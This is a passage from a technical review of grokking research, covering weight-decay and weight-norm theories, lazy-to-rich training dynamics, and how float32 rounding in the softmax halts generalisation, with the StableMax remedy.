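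The fall came at almost the same dataset size for every strength of weight decay they tried. They had predicted this too, because stronger decay increases the penalty on both solutions without changing which one is penalised less. The prediction was a demanding test because one might easily have expected stronger decay to protect the general solution. They also found ungrokking in other modular arithmetic and permutation tasks, and in most of them the transition again hardly depended on decay strength.

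Ungrokking follows a switch to a smaller dataset, but a network can also lose its ability to generalise when its training set stays the same. In *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, Prakash and Martin (2025) trained a network on MNIST without weight decay for ten million steps. Test accuracy rose late, despite a growing weight norm, and eventually fell to about 50 per cent.

### Partial generalisation near the critical size

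Near the critical dataset size, the theory allowed training to settle either on one solution or on a mixture that left test accuracy somewhere in the middle. Varma and colleagues call late but partial generalisation semi-grokking. They looked for it in 200 runs, with ten random seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, or 12 to 16 per cent of the table. At least six runs clearly showed it when training ended, including one with a test accuracy of 83 per cent.

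Semi-grokking is weaker evidence than ungrokking because the theory didn't require it, and because the networks in the six runs may still have been changing when training stopped. In another run, with 1,532 examples, test accuracy rose to about 55 per cent after 8 million steps, stayed there for roughly 10 million more, and then reached 100 per cent as the weight norm suddenly dropped. Varma and colleagues suspected that this network had found a more efficient version of the general solution, and that many of their semi-grokked networks would have generalised fully with more training.

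The critical size also varies with the network's starting point. One network trained from scratch on about 2,000 examples reached roughly 70 per cent test accuracy, while networks that had already generalised kept about the same accuracy when trained further on 800 to 1,000. If only the relative efficiency of the two solutions mattered, the starting point should make no difference. Varma and colleagues concluded that the critical size is an oversimplified concept, because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

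They consider the theory's reliance on weight decay its biggest limitation. The division network of Power and colleagues generalised without weight decay, so decay can't be the only reason networks move from memorising to generalising. They suggest that gradient descent also favours the general solution, though more weakly, and that its effect adds to that of weight decay. This would explain why grokking slows as decay weakens but doesn't always disappear, though they did not test it.

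### Effects that come with a change in norm

Weight decay clearly has a large effect on which solution a network ends up with, and the ungrokking experiments are hard to explain without something like a difference in efficiency between solutions. But the experiments from this period don't isolate the weight norm as the cause of the delay.

Enlarging the initial weights, as in the MNIST experiment, also enlarges the logits and, with an Adam-style optimiser, makes each step change the direction of the weight vector less. A resulting delay in generalisation could come from the larger norm, the larger logits or the slower change in direction. Holding the norm constant on modular addition is ambiguous in the same way, because it also limits the logits and prevents changes in the norm from altering the relative size of the updates.

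Removing weight decay can also let the logits grow until the gradients are too small to register in float32. The unregularised networks of Nanda and colleagues may have failed to generalise because their weights were too large, because memorisation carried no penalty, or because their gradients had become too small to train them. Nanda and colleagues found that other forms of regularisation could replace weight decay, which suggests that directly reducing the weight norm isn't essential.

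Even with weight decay, a network's logits can grow, making it more confident, while its weight norm falls. A plot of the norm alone would not show that change. In one run that Varma and colleagues examined, the network had fitted its training set by step 200. Over the next 1,300 steps, the weight norm fell while the correct-answer logits from both the memorising and the generalising circuits rose. Test loss began to fall only around step 3,500.

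## 2023 to 2025: theories of slow norm reduction, and results that do not fit them

A homogeneous network can make the same classifications at any weight norm, so limits on what it can represent at each norm can't explain the link that Liu and colleagues found between norm and generalisation. Lyu, Jin and colleagues pointed this out in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023) and looked for an explanation in how training moves the weights. Other theorists did the same between 2023 and 2025. In most of their accounts, training first finds nearby weights that fit the data, then much more slowly changes the features the network computes.

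### Lazy and rich training

If the weights $w$ stay close to their initial values $w_0$, the output of a network on an input $x$ is approximately

$$f(w, x) \approx f(w_0, x) + \nabla f(w_0, x) \cdot (w - w_0).$$

The gradient $\nabla f(w_0, x)$ measures how sensitive the output is to each weight at the start of training. While the approximation holds, the network is a linear model that uses these sensitivities as fixed features of the input, and training only sets how much each one counts. Theorists call this lazy training, or the kernel regime. In rich training, the weights move far enough for the features to change.

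A network with many more weights than training examples can usually fit its training set lazily, with little change to its initial features. Whether it also generalises depends on how well those mostly random features suit the task.

The scale of the output largely determines which regime a network is in. For example, suppose a network with a single weight, $f(w) = \alpha(w^2 - 1)$, starts at $w = 1$ and has to output 1. With $\alpha = 100$, the weight only needs to rise to 1.005, and the output's sensitivity to the weight, $2\alpha w$, changes by 0.5%. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the weight has to reach 3.3, and the sensitivity more than triples. Large initial weights have a similar effect to a large $\alpha$, because a small relative change in them is enough to fit the data.

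### Late generalisation without weight decay

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, proposed that a network groks when it first fits the training set with its initial features and then learns better ones. In their account, grokking requires neither weight decay nor a falling weight norm.

They supported this with a two-layer MLP trained on addition modulo 23, using plain gradient descent, mean squared error and no weight decay. The network generalised late, and its weight norm rose during training, so neither a slingshot in an adaptive optimiser nor shrinking weights can explain that run. However, they trained on 90 per cent of the table, which made generalising easier and left only about 53 pairs for testing. The result therefore has little bearing on why networks trained on 30 per cent of a larger table fail without regularisation.

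They analyse a regression task mathematically. Each input is $D$ random numbers, and the target is half the square of one particular weighted sum of them. The initial features of their two-layer network favour linear functions. To learn a quadratic function, a lazy network would need a number of examples proportional to $D^2$, while a network that learns features needs far fewer. With an amount of data between the two, the network can generalise only outside the lazy regime. In the run they examined in detail, the test loss rose at first, while the network was fitting a linear function. After 1,000 to 2,000 passes through the data, the weights began to align with the right weighted sum and the test loss fell. The weight norm rose here too.

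Kumar and colleagues use "grokking" in a slightly different sense, following the loss instead of the accuracy. They note that the network memorises its training set imperfectly in the lazy phase. This matters because, with squared error, a perfect fit leaves no gradient, and without weight decay the weights would then stop changing. As $\alpha$ becomes very large, their networks remain lazy and generalise poorly.

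The theory also predicts that the delay depends on how well the initial features suit the labels. To test this, Kumar and colleagues ranked label patterns by how easily the initial features could express them. A network trained on the top-ranked pattern generalised immediately, one trained on the 70th generalised late, and one trained on the 100th never generalised.

They then varied the output multiplier $\alpha$ in networks from earlier grokking studies. On the MNIST task of Liu and colleagues, an $\alpha$ of 0.0001 removed the delay without changing the initial weight norm. In the one-layer transformer of Nanda and colleagues, which uses cross-entropy and AdamW, an $\alpha$ of 0.15 removed the delay. Weight decay and $\alpha$ had opposite effects. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, raising the decay from 1 to 5 removed the delay, and then raising $\alpha$ to 1.4 brought it back. *Position* (2025),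 a paper that argues for studying simple linear models first, treats grokking as a special case of poor initialisation.

So the initial weight norm doesn't determine the delay by itself. It's less clear that laziness does, because $\alpha$ is an inverse output temperature and directly changes the size of the logits. For two-layer networks, Kumar and colleagues found that the effects of the initial weight scale $\sigma$ and the multiplier $\alpha$ depend approximately on the product $\sigma^2\alpha$. The same product sets the logit scale in a two-layer homogeneous network, so these sweeps can't separate the effect of laziness from that of large logits.

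The transformer fits their theory less well than the smaller networks do. Its loss soon diverged from that of the lazy approximation, but it still grokked. They attribute the divergence to weight decay. They concluded that a switch from lazy to rich training is sufficient for delayed generalisation but not necessary.

### Weight decay as the way out of lazy training

Lyu and colleagues kept weight decay in their theory and proved how long the lazy phase lasts. Their theorem covers homogeneous networks of any depth whose initial output is zero. The initial weights are $\sigma$ times a fixed vector $\bar\theta$, with $\sigma$ large, and the weight decay $\lambda$ is small but not zero. The weights follow gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The loss is either squared error or, for two classes, an exponential loss that behaves like cross-entropy once the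 network is confident. They assumed that lazy training can fit the training set and that the network is smooth, which excludes ReLU.

Early in training, the weights are approximately

$$\theta(t) \approx \sigma e^{-\lambda t}\,\bar\theta.$$

Weight decay shrinks the weight vector while its direction hardly changes. In a homogeneous network with $L$ layers, the norm multiplies the output by $(\sigma e^{-\lambda t})^L$. As long as this factor is large, a tiny turn of the weight vector is enough to fit every training example, so training stays lazy. The factor falls to 1 at

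$$t = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\sigma.$$

After that, a tiny turn no longer produces large enough outputs, and the network can keep its fit only by changing direction substantially.

At 90 per cent of this time, in the limit of large $\sigma$, the network still classifies inputs exactly as the best lazy model would. By 110 per cent, the weights have reached a direction that meets the first-order conditions for the smallest norm that fits the data. The same holds for 99 and 101 per cent, or any other pair of fractions on either side, so the share of training taken up by the switch shrinks to zero as $\sigma$ grows. This was the first proof that the jump should be sudden. Solutions that don't have the smallest norm can also satisfy the first-order conditions, which weakens the result.

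The formula has the same form as the earlier estimate of the delay, $\frac{1}{\eta\lambda}\ln\frac{w_0}{w_c}$, but it defines the critical norm $w_c$ as the norm below which the network can no longer fit its training set lazily.

Lyu and colleagues also trained a two-layer ReLU network on addition modulo 97 with full-batch gradient descent, a learning rate of 0.002 and a weight decay of 0.0001. Training accuracy reached 100 per cent within a million steps, and test accuracy jumped to 100 per cent after about ten times as many. At these settings, weight decay alone takes five million steps to shrink the weights by a factor of 2.7, which is the same order of magnitude as the delay. The jump came later when they enlarged the initial weights or weakened the decay.

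A 97-by-97 multiplication table illustrates the two phases. The network sees 5 per cent of the entries. A lazy model fits those and predicts zero for the rest. The solution with the smallest norm should recover the whole table, because every row is a multiple of every other. In the experiment, gradient descent fitted the visible entries in about 10 steps, but the test loss fell only after about a million.

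The theorem does not guarantee that the solution with the smaller norm generalises better. Lyu and colleagues built a two-class task where it generalises worse. A simple network reached 100 per cent test accuracy while still in the lazy regime, but later fell to nearly chance (50 per cent) while still fitting the training set. They call this "misgrokking". A falling norm therefore helps only when the task has a low-norm solution that generalises.

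### Cross-entropy without weight decay

The same reasoning suggests why plain gradient descent on cross-entropy could take impractically long to leave the lazy phase without weight decay. Lyu and Li showed that the logits keep growing, but only roughly in proportion to $\ln t$. For a lazy network to produce logits of size $q$, its weights must move a distance, relative to their initial norm, proportional to $q/\sigma^L$. This relative distance becomes large only once $\ln t$ reaches a multiple of $\sigma^L$, so the time needed is exponential in $\sigma^L$.

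Doubling the initial weights of a two-layer network multiplies the exponent by four, which raises the wait to the fourth power. A wait of 10,000 units would become roughly $10^{16}$. With weight decay, the same doubling adds only $(\ln 2)/\lambda$ to the wait.

This is a rough estimate for large initial weights, and it doesn't carry over to Adam, which enlarges small gradients. Nor does it mean gradient descent always gets stuck. Lyu and colleagues report that training without weight decay eventually led to perfect generalisation on modular addition, but without a sharp jump.

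### Shrinking the weights without losing the fit

In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) proved that gradient flow with extremely weak weight decay $\lambda$ has two phases. The first is fast and ends near the solution that lazy training would find. The second is slow, on a timescale of $1/\lambda$, and the weights drift along a set of solutions where the unpenalised loss has zero gradient, in the direction that reduces their norm fastest.

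In concurrent work, *The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) proved a similar result for squared error and illustrated it with a two-weight model. The model computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, starts with weights (−1, 1), and has to learn addition from the single example 1 + 1 = 2. Any two weights that sum to 2 fit this example, but only (1, 1) adds other numbers correctly.

| Stage | Weights | Training loss | Squared norm | Test loss |
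|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (−1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Example fitted | (0, 2) | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| End of norm reduction | (1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The test loss here is the expected squared error on pairs of random inputs with mean 0 and variance 1.

The loss depends only on the sum of the weights, so its gradient raises both equally, by 1 each, until the sum is 2, and leaves the difference between them unchanged. Weight decay then shrinks the difference towards zero while the loss holds the sum almost in place. In Musat's convention, the difference decays as $e^{-2\lambda t}$, so halving the weight decay doubles the delay. In his runs, the training loss became very low after about 10 steps and the test loss after a few hundred.

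The squared norm rises from 2 to 4 and then returns to 2. Comparing the norm before and after training would show no change, even though the fall from 4 to 2 accounts for all the generalisation after the fit. Kumar and colleagues argued against the norm account on the grounds that their generalising networks ended with a larger norm than they started with. That comparison alone isn't decisive, but their networks also generalised without weight decay, which is much stronger evidence against the account.

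Musat's theorem applies to smooth networks of any depth that have enough weights to memorise the data. He also trained small two-layer ReLU networks on modular addition and compared each update with the direction that would reduce the norm fastest without losing the fit. The two agreed most closely while the networks were generalising. The theorem does not apply to cross-entropy, because finite logits never give a loss of exactly zero, so there is no set of zero-loss solutions to move along.

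### An error signal that weight decay keeps alive

*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) gives weight decay another role. Tian analysed two-layer networks trained with squared error and divided their learning into three stages.

In the lazy stage, the output layer fits the labels using the random features of the hidden layer, and the hidden layer learns only from the remaining error. Without weight decay, this error shrinks to zero, but weight decay keeps the output weights slightly too small for a perfect fit, so some error remains. For small $\lambda$, the resulting signal to the hidden layer is proportional to $\lambda$ and carries information about the labels.

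In the second stage, each hidden neuron follows this signal independently. Tian showed that it climbs an "energy function", which measures how strongly the neuron's output is related to the labels. For addition with an odd modulus and neurons that square their input, he proved that every peak of the function is a wave of a single frequency. Nanda and colleagues found the same kind of Fourier features in trained transformers. In the third stage, the neurons begin to affect one another, and the remaining error steers them towards features that the network still lacks.

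Tian compared training with and without weight decay on addition modulo 71, using 2,048 hidden neurons and 40 per cent of the pairs. Over 15 random seeds, networks with a weight decay of 0.0002 grokked and those with none did not. The norm account predicts the same outcome as Tian's, so the comparison doesn't favour either. Unlike the norm account, Tian's would allow the hidden layer to go on learning without a fall in the norm if some training error remained for a reason other than weight decay. The regression network of Kumar and colleagues, which fitted its data imperfectly at first, is at least consistent with this.

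These mathematical results cover a fairly narrow range of conditions.

| Analysis | Loss | Network | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Squared error | Two layers, output weights fixed | None |
| Lyu and colleagues | Squared error, or exponential loss with two classes | Smooth, homogeneous, any depth | Small |
| Musat | Squared error | Smooth, any depth | Approaching zero |
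| Tian | Squared error | Two layers | Small |

None of these theories covers a transformer trained on 113 classes with cross-entropy and AdamW, which is the experiment that most papers on grokking are meant to explain.

### Other penalties, and a growing norm

Weight decay penalises the ordinary weight norm, or L2 norm. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) replaced weight decay with penalties on other properties of the weights, including the L1 norm and the nuclear norm. Penalising the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values, favours sparse solutions, in which many weights are zero. Penalising the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, favours matrices of low rank, which have few independent rows.

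An MLP trained on 40 per cent of the table for addition modulo 97 grokked with either penalty in place of weight decay, and weaker penalties delayed generalisation for longer. With the L1 penalty, the L2 norm increased during training while the network generalised.

An example with two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose the training data require only that $w_1 + 2w_2 = 2$, and the rule that generalises is the sparse solution (0, 1). The solution with the smallest L2 norm is (0.4, 0.8), whose norm is 0.89. Moving from there to (0, 1) lowers the sum of absolute values from 1.2 to 1 but raises the L2 norm to 1. An L1 penalty therefore moves the weights towards the right rule while the L2 norm grows, whereas weight decay moves them away from it. In a larger version of this problem, in which a linear model must recover a sparse vector, Notsawo and colleagues found that weight decay alone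 caused an abrupt change in test error but no generalisation, whatever the initial scale.

They also proved that the delay is proportional to $1/(\eta\beta)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The result holds for a wide class of penalties, provided that the loss is well behaved near the initial weights and that a low penalty goes with generalisation. Because the same relation holds for penalties on quantities entirely different from the L2 norm, it weakens one of the main arguments for the norm account, which is that the delay doubles when weight decay halves, as expected if the L2 norm has to fall. The relation is evidence that a weak penalty causes slow movement among solutions that fit the training data, but not that the L2 norm is the quantity that matters.

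### Ten million steps without a penalty

Prakash and Martin saw test accuracy on MNIST rise late and eventually collapse. They trained a three-layer MLP on 1,000 images using AdamW with no explicit penalty, and multiplied the usual initial weights by eight. Test accuracy started to climb quickly after about 100,000 steps and peaked at about a million, with the weight norm still growing. They say the rising norm confirms what Satvik Golechha saw a year earlier in *Progress measures for grokking on real-world tasks* (2024), where networks also grokked without weight decay.

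They used squared error and 64-bit numbers, so softmax rounding can't have caused the collapse or delayed the generalisation before it. The collapse also differs from ungrokking and misgrokking, because the theories behind both depend on weight decay.

Prakash and Martin repeated the experiment with a weight decay of 0.01. Test accuracy fell slightly from its peak, then stayed close to it for a long time. In this setting, the network could generalise without weight decay but may have needed it to keep generalising.

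They looked for a cause in the eigenvalues of each layer's weights, which follow a power law at the upper end. The average exponent was about 4.0 before generalisation, 2.9 at the best test accuracy and 1.1 after the collapse. They interpret values below 2 as a sign of overfitting. The exponent tracks the collapse in this network, but they don't know how the layers overfit, and they tested only one architecture on one dataset.

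### A model with an exact delay

Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, proved that delayed generalisation can occur without weight decay, using a model simple enough to give a formula for the delay. Each input has one useful feature, equal to $\varepsilon$ for one class and $-\varepsilon$ for the other, and $d$ features of pure noise. The model is linear in its inputs. Its coefficient on the useful feature is a product of two weights, $uv$, and its coefficient on each noise feature is a single weight. It is trained with squared error and gradient flow.

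Some noise features match the training labels by chance, and with enough of them the model can quickly classify most of the training set correctly. The useful feature is slow to contribute because $\varepsilon$ is small and because a product of two small weights grows slowly at first, as in the simulation of Varma and colleagues. Test accuracy depends on the ratio of the useful contribution to the total size of the noise weights, so it stays low until the useful contribution has grown and the noise weights have shrunk.

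With $n$ training examples, the delay is a multiple of

$$\ell = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon(1 - d/n)}.$$

For 400 examples, 360 noise features and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\ell$ is 500 units of time. If the useful feature starts with a thousandth of its eventual contribution, Gning and Dohmatob's formula gives a time of about 4,250 units to reach 95 per cent test accuracy without weight decay. If it starts with a hundredth, the time falls to about 3,100 units. In their simulations, the delays matched the predictions closely.

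Weight decay makes this model generalise later. A decay of 0.0001 lengthens the predicted delay to about 5,200 units. At 0.001 the model never reaches 95 per cent, because learning the useful feature would add more to the penalty than it would remove from the training error. On modular addition, stronger decay shortens the delay until it becomes too strong for the network to fit its training data. Whether weight decay lengthens or shortens the delay therefore depends on how large the penalty is for the solution that generalises.

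The proof requires fewer noise features than training examples, so the noise features can't fit the labels exactly. The remaining error trains the useful feature, much as the error preserved by weight decay trains the hidden layer in Tian's theory. With more noise features than examples, the noise weights can fit every label, and in the simplified dynamics the model ends at chance. The networks used for modular arithmetic seem closer to this second case, because they have enough weights to memorise the whole training set. The model therefore shows that a delay can occur without weight decay, but it doesn't explain how an overparameterised network like the one in the 2022 division run generalised without it.

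### How much of the norm account survives

Delayed generalisation does not always require a falling weight norm. Both Kumar and colleagues and Prakash and Martin observed late generalisation with a rising norm and no weight decay, and Notsawo and colleagues observed it on modular addition with another penalty. These results come from different tasks, optimisers and network depths.

The idea that low-norm solutions generalise because their norm is low has also lost support. In misgrokking and in the recovery of sparse vectors, the solution with the smallest L2 norm is the wrong one. Kumar and colleagues object to Varma and colleagues' efficiency argument on similar grounds. They accept that a network moves from a memorising solution to a generalising one, but in their two tasks the generalising solution had the larger norm.

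A narrower version of the norm account is well supported. If weight decay is the only regulariser, the network has already fitted its training set, and a low-norm solution generalises, then slow norm reduction can produce both the delay and its dependence on $\lambda$. Lyu and colleagues, Boursier and colleagues and Musat proved versions of this, and none of the counterexamples meets all three conditions. These proofs show that reducing the norm changes the solution in such a network, but not whether the norm itself matters or only the logits and features that change with it. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) calls the causal relationship between weight norm and delayed generalisation unclear.

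The evidence is thinnest for the case that prompted the debate, in which networks train with cross-entropy on a small share of the addition table, without regularisation. Kumar and colleagues, Prakash and Martin, and Gning and Dohmatob all used squared error in their experiments without weight decay. Nanda and colleagues had found no generalisation in the cross-entropy case, and a rising norm on MNIST doesn't explain why. Long lazy training might explain it, but Adam should shorten that phase. Prieto and colleagues later got networks of this kind to generalise without weight decay, and with a rising norm, by changing the softmax.

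## January 2025: rounding errors in the softmax as the reason generalisation stops

In January 2025, Prieto and colleagues argued that a network trained with cross-entropy and no regularisation can stop improving because of rounding. Once the network is confident enough about a training example, float32 arithmetic rounds the loss on that example to exactly zero and removes the part of the gradient that matters most. They presented this work at ICLR, a machine learning conference, later that year.

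### From a large margin to a zero gradient

When a computer adds two floating-point numbers of very different size, it can lose the smaller one, so that a + b returns a. Prieto and colleagues call this an absorption error. They call it softmax collapse when the correct answer's exponential absorbs all the others in the softmax sum.

*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* illustrates the problem with the logits 9, −9 and −9, where the first answer is correct. The logit margin is 17.3. Standard software subtracts the largest logit from all three, leaving 0, −18 and −18. Exponentiating these gives 1 and two terms of $1.52 \times 10^{-8}$. The exact sum is about 1.00000003, which float32 rounds to 1, so the wrong answers contribute nothing to the computed sum.

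The loss is the logarithm of this sum, which is now exactly 1, so the loss is zero. The probability of the correct answer is 1 divided by the sum, which is also 1, so the gradient for the correct logit, $p_y - 1$, is zero too. The gradients for the wrong logits stay nonzero because the computer calculates each one by dividing a small number by the sum, without adding that number to anything near 1.

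| Quantity | Exact value | Float32 value |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of exponentials | $1 + 3.05 \times 10^{-8}$ | 1 |
| Loss | $3.05 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0 |
| Gradient for the correct logit | $-3.05 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0 |
| Gradient for each wrong logit | $1.52 \times 10^{-8}$ | $1.52 \times 10^{-8}$ |

The exact gradients add up to zero, but the float32 gradients don't. Training still pushes the wrong logits down on this example but no longer pushes the correct one up, so the network's weights can still change after collapse. Prieto and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that losing the correct-class gradient is enough to stop generalisation.

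Subtracting the largest logit keeps the exponentials small enough to store, since float32 can't hold the exponential of anything above about 88, but it doesn't prevent absorption. Absorption depends on the ratios between the exponentials, and the subtraction leaves those unchanged because it divides every exponential by the same number. Without the subtraction, the sum in the example would start from $e^9$, or about 8,103. Neighbouring float32 numbers are about 0.0005 apart there, so adding $e^{-9}$, about 0.0001, would still change nothing.

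### Where the cliff lies

With a margin of $m$, the wrong answers together add $e^{-m}$ to the 1 in the sum. In a format with $b$ significant binary digits, the next number above 1 is $1 + 2^{1-b}$. Computers normally round to the nearest representable number, so anything smaller than half that gap, $2^{-b}$, disappears. Maaz (2026), in *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, derived the resulting condition for collapse:

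$$m > b \ln 2.$$

*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* calls this threshold the precision cliff.

| Format | Significant binary digits | Cliff |
|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 8 | 5.5 |
| float16 | 11 | 7.6 |
| float32 | 24 | 16.6 |
| float64 | 53 | 36.7 |

Maaz also ran an automated search for inputs on which PyTorch's softmax breaks down in float64. One failure it found was the pair of logits 0 and 37, whose gap is just large enough for the larger probability to round to exactly 1. PyTorch computed that probability's derivative as zero with respect to its own logit, but as about $-8.5 \times 10^{-17}$ with respect to the other logit.

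The float32 loss becomes zero at a margin of about 24 ln 2, or 16.6, but *Grokking or Glitching?* puts the threshold at 23 ln 2, or 15.9. Prieto and colleagues likewise write that adding anything below $2^{-23}$ to 1 leaves it unchanged. That figure is the full gap between 1 and the next float32 number, and rounding to nearest rounds up any addition between half a gap and a full gap. At a margin of 16.2, for example, the wrong answers add $9.2 \times 10^{-8}$, and float32 stores the sum as $1 + 1.19 \times 10^{-7}$, which makes the loss about 30 per cent too high rather than zero.

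*Grokking or Glitching?* also measures the distance differently, from the correct logit to the largest wrong one. In the three-logit example this distance is 18, slightly more than the margin of 17.3. With 112 equally likely wrong answers, it would exceed the margin by 4.7. Which measure predicts collapse better depends on the order in which the computer adds the terms. If it starts with 1 and adds the wrong answers' terms one at a time, rounding can erase each of them, even if their sum would have been large enough to change the result.

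### Accuracy stops rising when collapse begins

Prieto and colleagues tested their explanation on an MLP with two hidden layers of 200 units, trained on addition modulo 113 with AdamW and no weight decay. The training set was 40, 60 or 70 per cent of the addition table, or roughly 5,100, 7,700 or 8,900 equations, and they calculated the softmax in float16, float32 or float64. Throughout training they recorded the share of training examples on which the softmax had collapsed.

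On the larger training sets, test accuracy started to rise without any regularisation, then stopped rising as collapse set in. The rise stopped earlier in float32 than in float64, and earlier still in float16, which also gave lower test accuracy. When the network trained on 40 per cent of the table, collapse came before test accuracy had risen, even in float64. Prieto and colleagues attribute this to smaller training sets being easier to memorise, which makes collapse happen sooner.

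The comparison between precisions is the best evidence in the paper, because it leaves the task, the network, the optimiser and the formula for the loss unchanged. It also explains why some networks in Power and colleagues' 2022 experiments generalised without regularisation, but only when trained on a large share of the data. The evidence is weaker for training on 40 per cent of the data, the setting closest to most grokking experiments. More precision did not change test accuracy there, so those runs alone can't show that the network would have generalised without rounding errors.

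Adam's ε makes float64 runs harder to interpret. Near the float64 cliff, the correct-class gradient on an example is about $10^{-16}$. With the default ε of $10^{-8}$, a steady gradient of that size moves a weight by only a hundred-millionth of the full step. Prieto and colleagues found that too large an ε sometimes stopped learning before collapse did. *Grokking or Glitching?* says that training runs of ordinary length generally cannot reach the float64 cliff. Diagnosing collapse in float64 therefore requires checking how many examples have collapsed, because a flat test curve can have other causes.

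Prieto and colleagues saw the same pattern with SGD when they divided the learning rate by the size of the gradient at every step, so the effect isn't specific to Adam. Ordinary SGD has another rounding error, because the updates become too small to change the weights as the gradients shrink. For example, a float32 weight of 0.1 stays the same if the update is smaller than about $4 \times 10^{-9}$. In an MLP trained on 30 per cent of the table, the share of updates lost in this way rose substantially, while the share of gradients that were exactly zero stayed about the same. Because of these lost updates, they couldn't demonstrate grokking with plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate.

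### Removing the correct-class gradient by hand

Prieto and colleagues tested whether a missing correct-class gradient is enough to stop generalisation by removing it from epoch 6,000 onwards in a network that normally generalises. Test accuracy stopped improving, much as it had when collapse occurred by itself.

The control experiment removed the correct class's gradient by multiplying its logit by zero, but this also changed the other gradients. For example, logits of 9, −9 and −9 become 0, −9 and −9, and the gradient for each wrong logit rises from $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$ to $1.2 \times 10^{-4}$, a factor of about 8,000. In a real collapse, those gradients remain tiny. Setting only the correct-class gradient to zero and leaving the logits alone would have imitated the collapse more closely.

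Collapse doesn't always prevent generalisation. The preprint *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (2026) compares float32 and float64 in networks trained on arithmetic modulo 59, with the weight norm held at the same value in both.

| Weight norm | Share collapsed in float32 | Grokking time in float32 | Grokking time in float64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 0% | 12,750 steps | 12,160 steps |
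| 68 | 31% | 25,400 steps | Not within 60,000 steps |

At the higher norm, only the float32 networks generalised, even though nearly a third of the softmax calculations had collapsed. The preprint treats this as a spurious effect of rounding and leaves the setting out of its main analysis. The result comes from a single setting, but it contradicts the idea that collapse can only stop learning. One possible reason is that partial collapse leaves many examples with accurate gradients, while the faulty gradients on the rest disturb the weights.

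A network may also escape from full collapse. Prieto and colleagues suggested that slingshots may help unregularised networks do so by restoring the missing gradients, but they did not test this.

### StableMax

Prieto and colleagues' main way of avoiding collapse was to replace the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows far more slowly. They call the result StableMax:

$$\text{StableMax}(z_k) = \frac{s(z_k)}{\sum_j s(z_j)}, \qquad s(x) = \begin{cases} x + 1 & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\[2pt] \dfrac{1}{1 - x} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

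The loss is still minus the logarithm of the correct answer's probability. For the logits 9, −9 and −9, $s$ gives 10, 0.1 and 0.1. These sum to 10.2, so the correct answer gets a probability of 0.98 and the loss is 0.02. The gradient for the correct logit is −0.002, which float32 represents easily.

StableMax can also collapse in principle, but only at much larger logits. If the correct logit is $x$ and two wrong ones are $-x$, the ordinary softmax collapses in float32 once $x$ exceeds about 8.7, while StableMax does so only when $x$ reaches about 5,800.

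Trained on 40 per cent of the table without weight decay, the MLP stayed at chance with the ordinary softmax but generalised with StableMax. Prieto and colleagues got the same result on other common grokking tasks, including a parity task. StableMax also worked for transformers.

The MLPs' weight norm rose substantially while they generalised. Earlier evidence of late generalisation with a rising norm and no regularisation came mostly from networks trained with squared error. The StableMax results extended that evidence to a classification loss and to a training set on which weight decay had seemed essential.

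One of these networks also had only a few strong Fourier frequencies in its output layer, similar to those Nanda and colleagues found in networks trained with weight decay. Prieto and colleagues call this comparison superficial, but it suggests that Fourier features can form without weight decay to remove the memorised solution.

*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* tests several other changes to the loss. One replaces the exponential with the quadratic $1 + x + x^2/2$, after subtracting the smallest logit from the rest. This led to grokking even sooner than StableMax did, but the gradient also passes through the subtraction, which acts as a form of regularisation. The researchers preferred StableMax because it doesn't have this side effect.

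Two further attempts were less successful. Dividing the logits by an output temperature of 100,000 only postponed collapse. A network with three layers of weights and no biases can undo that division by making every weight about 46 times as large. Label smoothing, which sets the target probability of the correct answer slightly below 1, prevented collapse, but the network generalised only partially, which Prieto and colleagues attribute to a separate bias that label smoothing introduces.

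### What StableMax changes apart from rounding

StableMax would change training even on a computer with unlimited precision, so its success doesn't prove that rounding was the obstacle. For the logits 9, −9 and −9, its correct-class gradient is about 64,000 times as large as the exact softmax gradient. A network might generalise because its gradients are larger, whether or not float32 would have rounded the original ones to zero.

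Softmax cross-entropy falls exponentially as the margin increases. With a correct logit of $x$ and two wrong logits of $-x$, the StableMax loss falls only as a power of $x$, at about $2/(1+x)^2$. If a wrong logit is positive, scaling up the logits can't bring the StableMax loss to zero.

| Logits | Softmax loss | StableMax loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.408 | 0.693 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.143 | 0.588 |
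| 8, 4, 0 | 0.018 | 0.511 |
| The same ratio, without limit | 0 | 0.405 |

The network can get the loss below 0.405 only by changing the ratio between the first two logits or pushing the second below zero. Scaling up the logits alone therefore lowers the loss less with StableMax than with softmax, even without rounding errors.

The shape of the loss also determines which examples influence training most. Suppose one example has a margin of 10 and another a margin of 20. Under a loss of $e^{-m}$, the first example's gradient is about 22,000 times as large as the second's, so training concentrates on the examples with the smallest margins. Under a loss of $m^{-2}$, the first example's gradient is only eight times as large as the second's.

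This difference can lead to a different solution even in exact arithmetic. In *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses*, Ji, Dudík and colleagues (2020) proved that when a linear classifier can separate the data perfectly, gradient descent on a loss with an exponential tail turns the weights towards the direction with the largest margin. A loss with a polynomial tail can lead to a direction with a poor margin instead. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) cites a follow-up study that also found no convergence to the largest margin for such losses.

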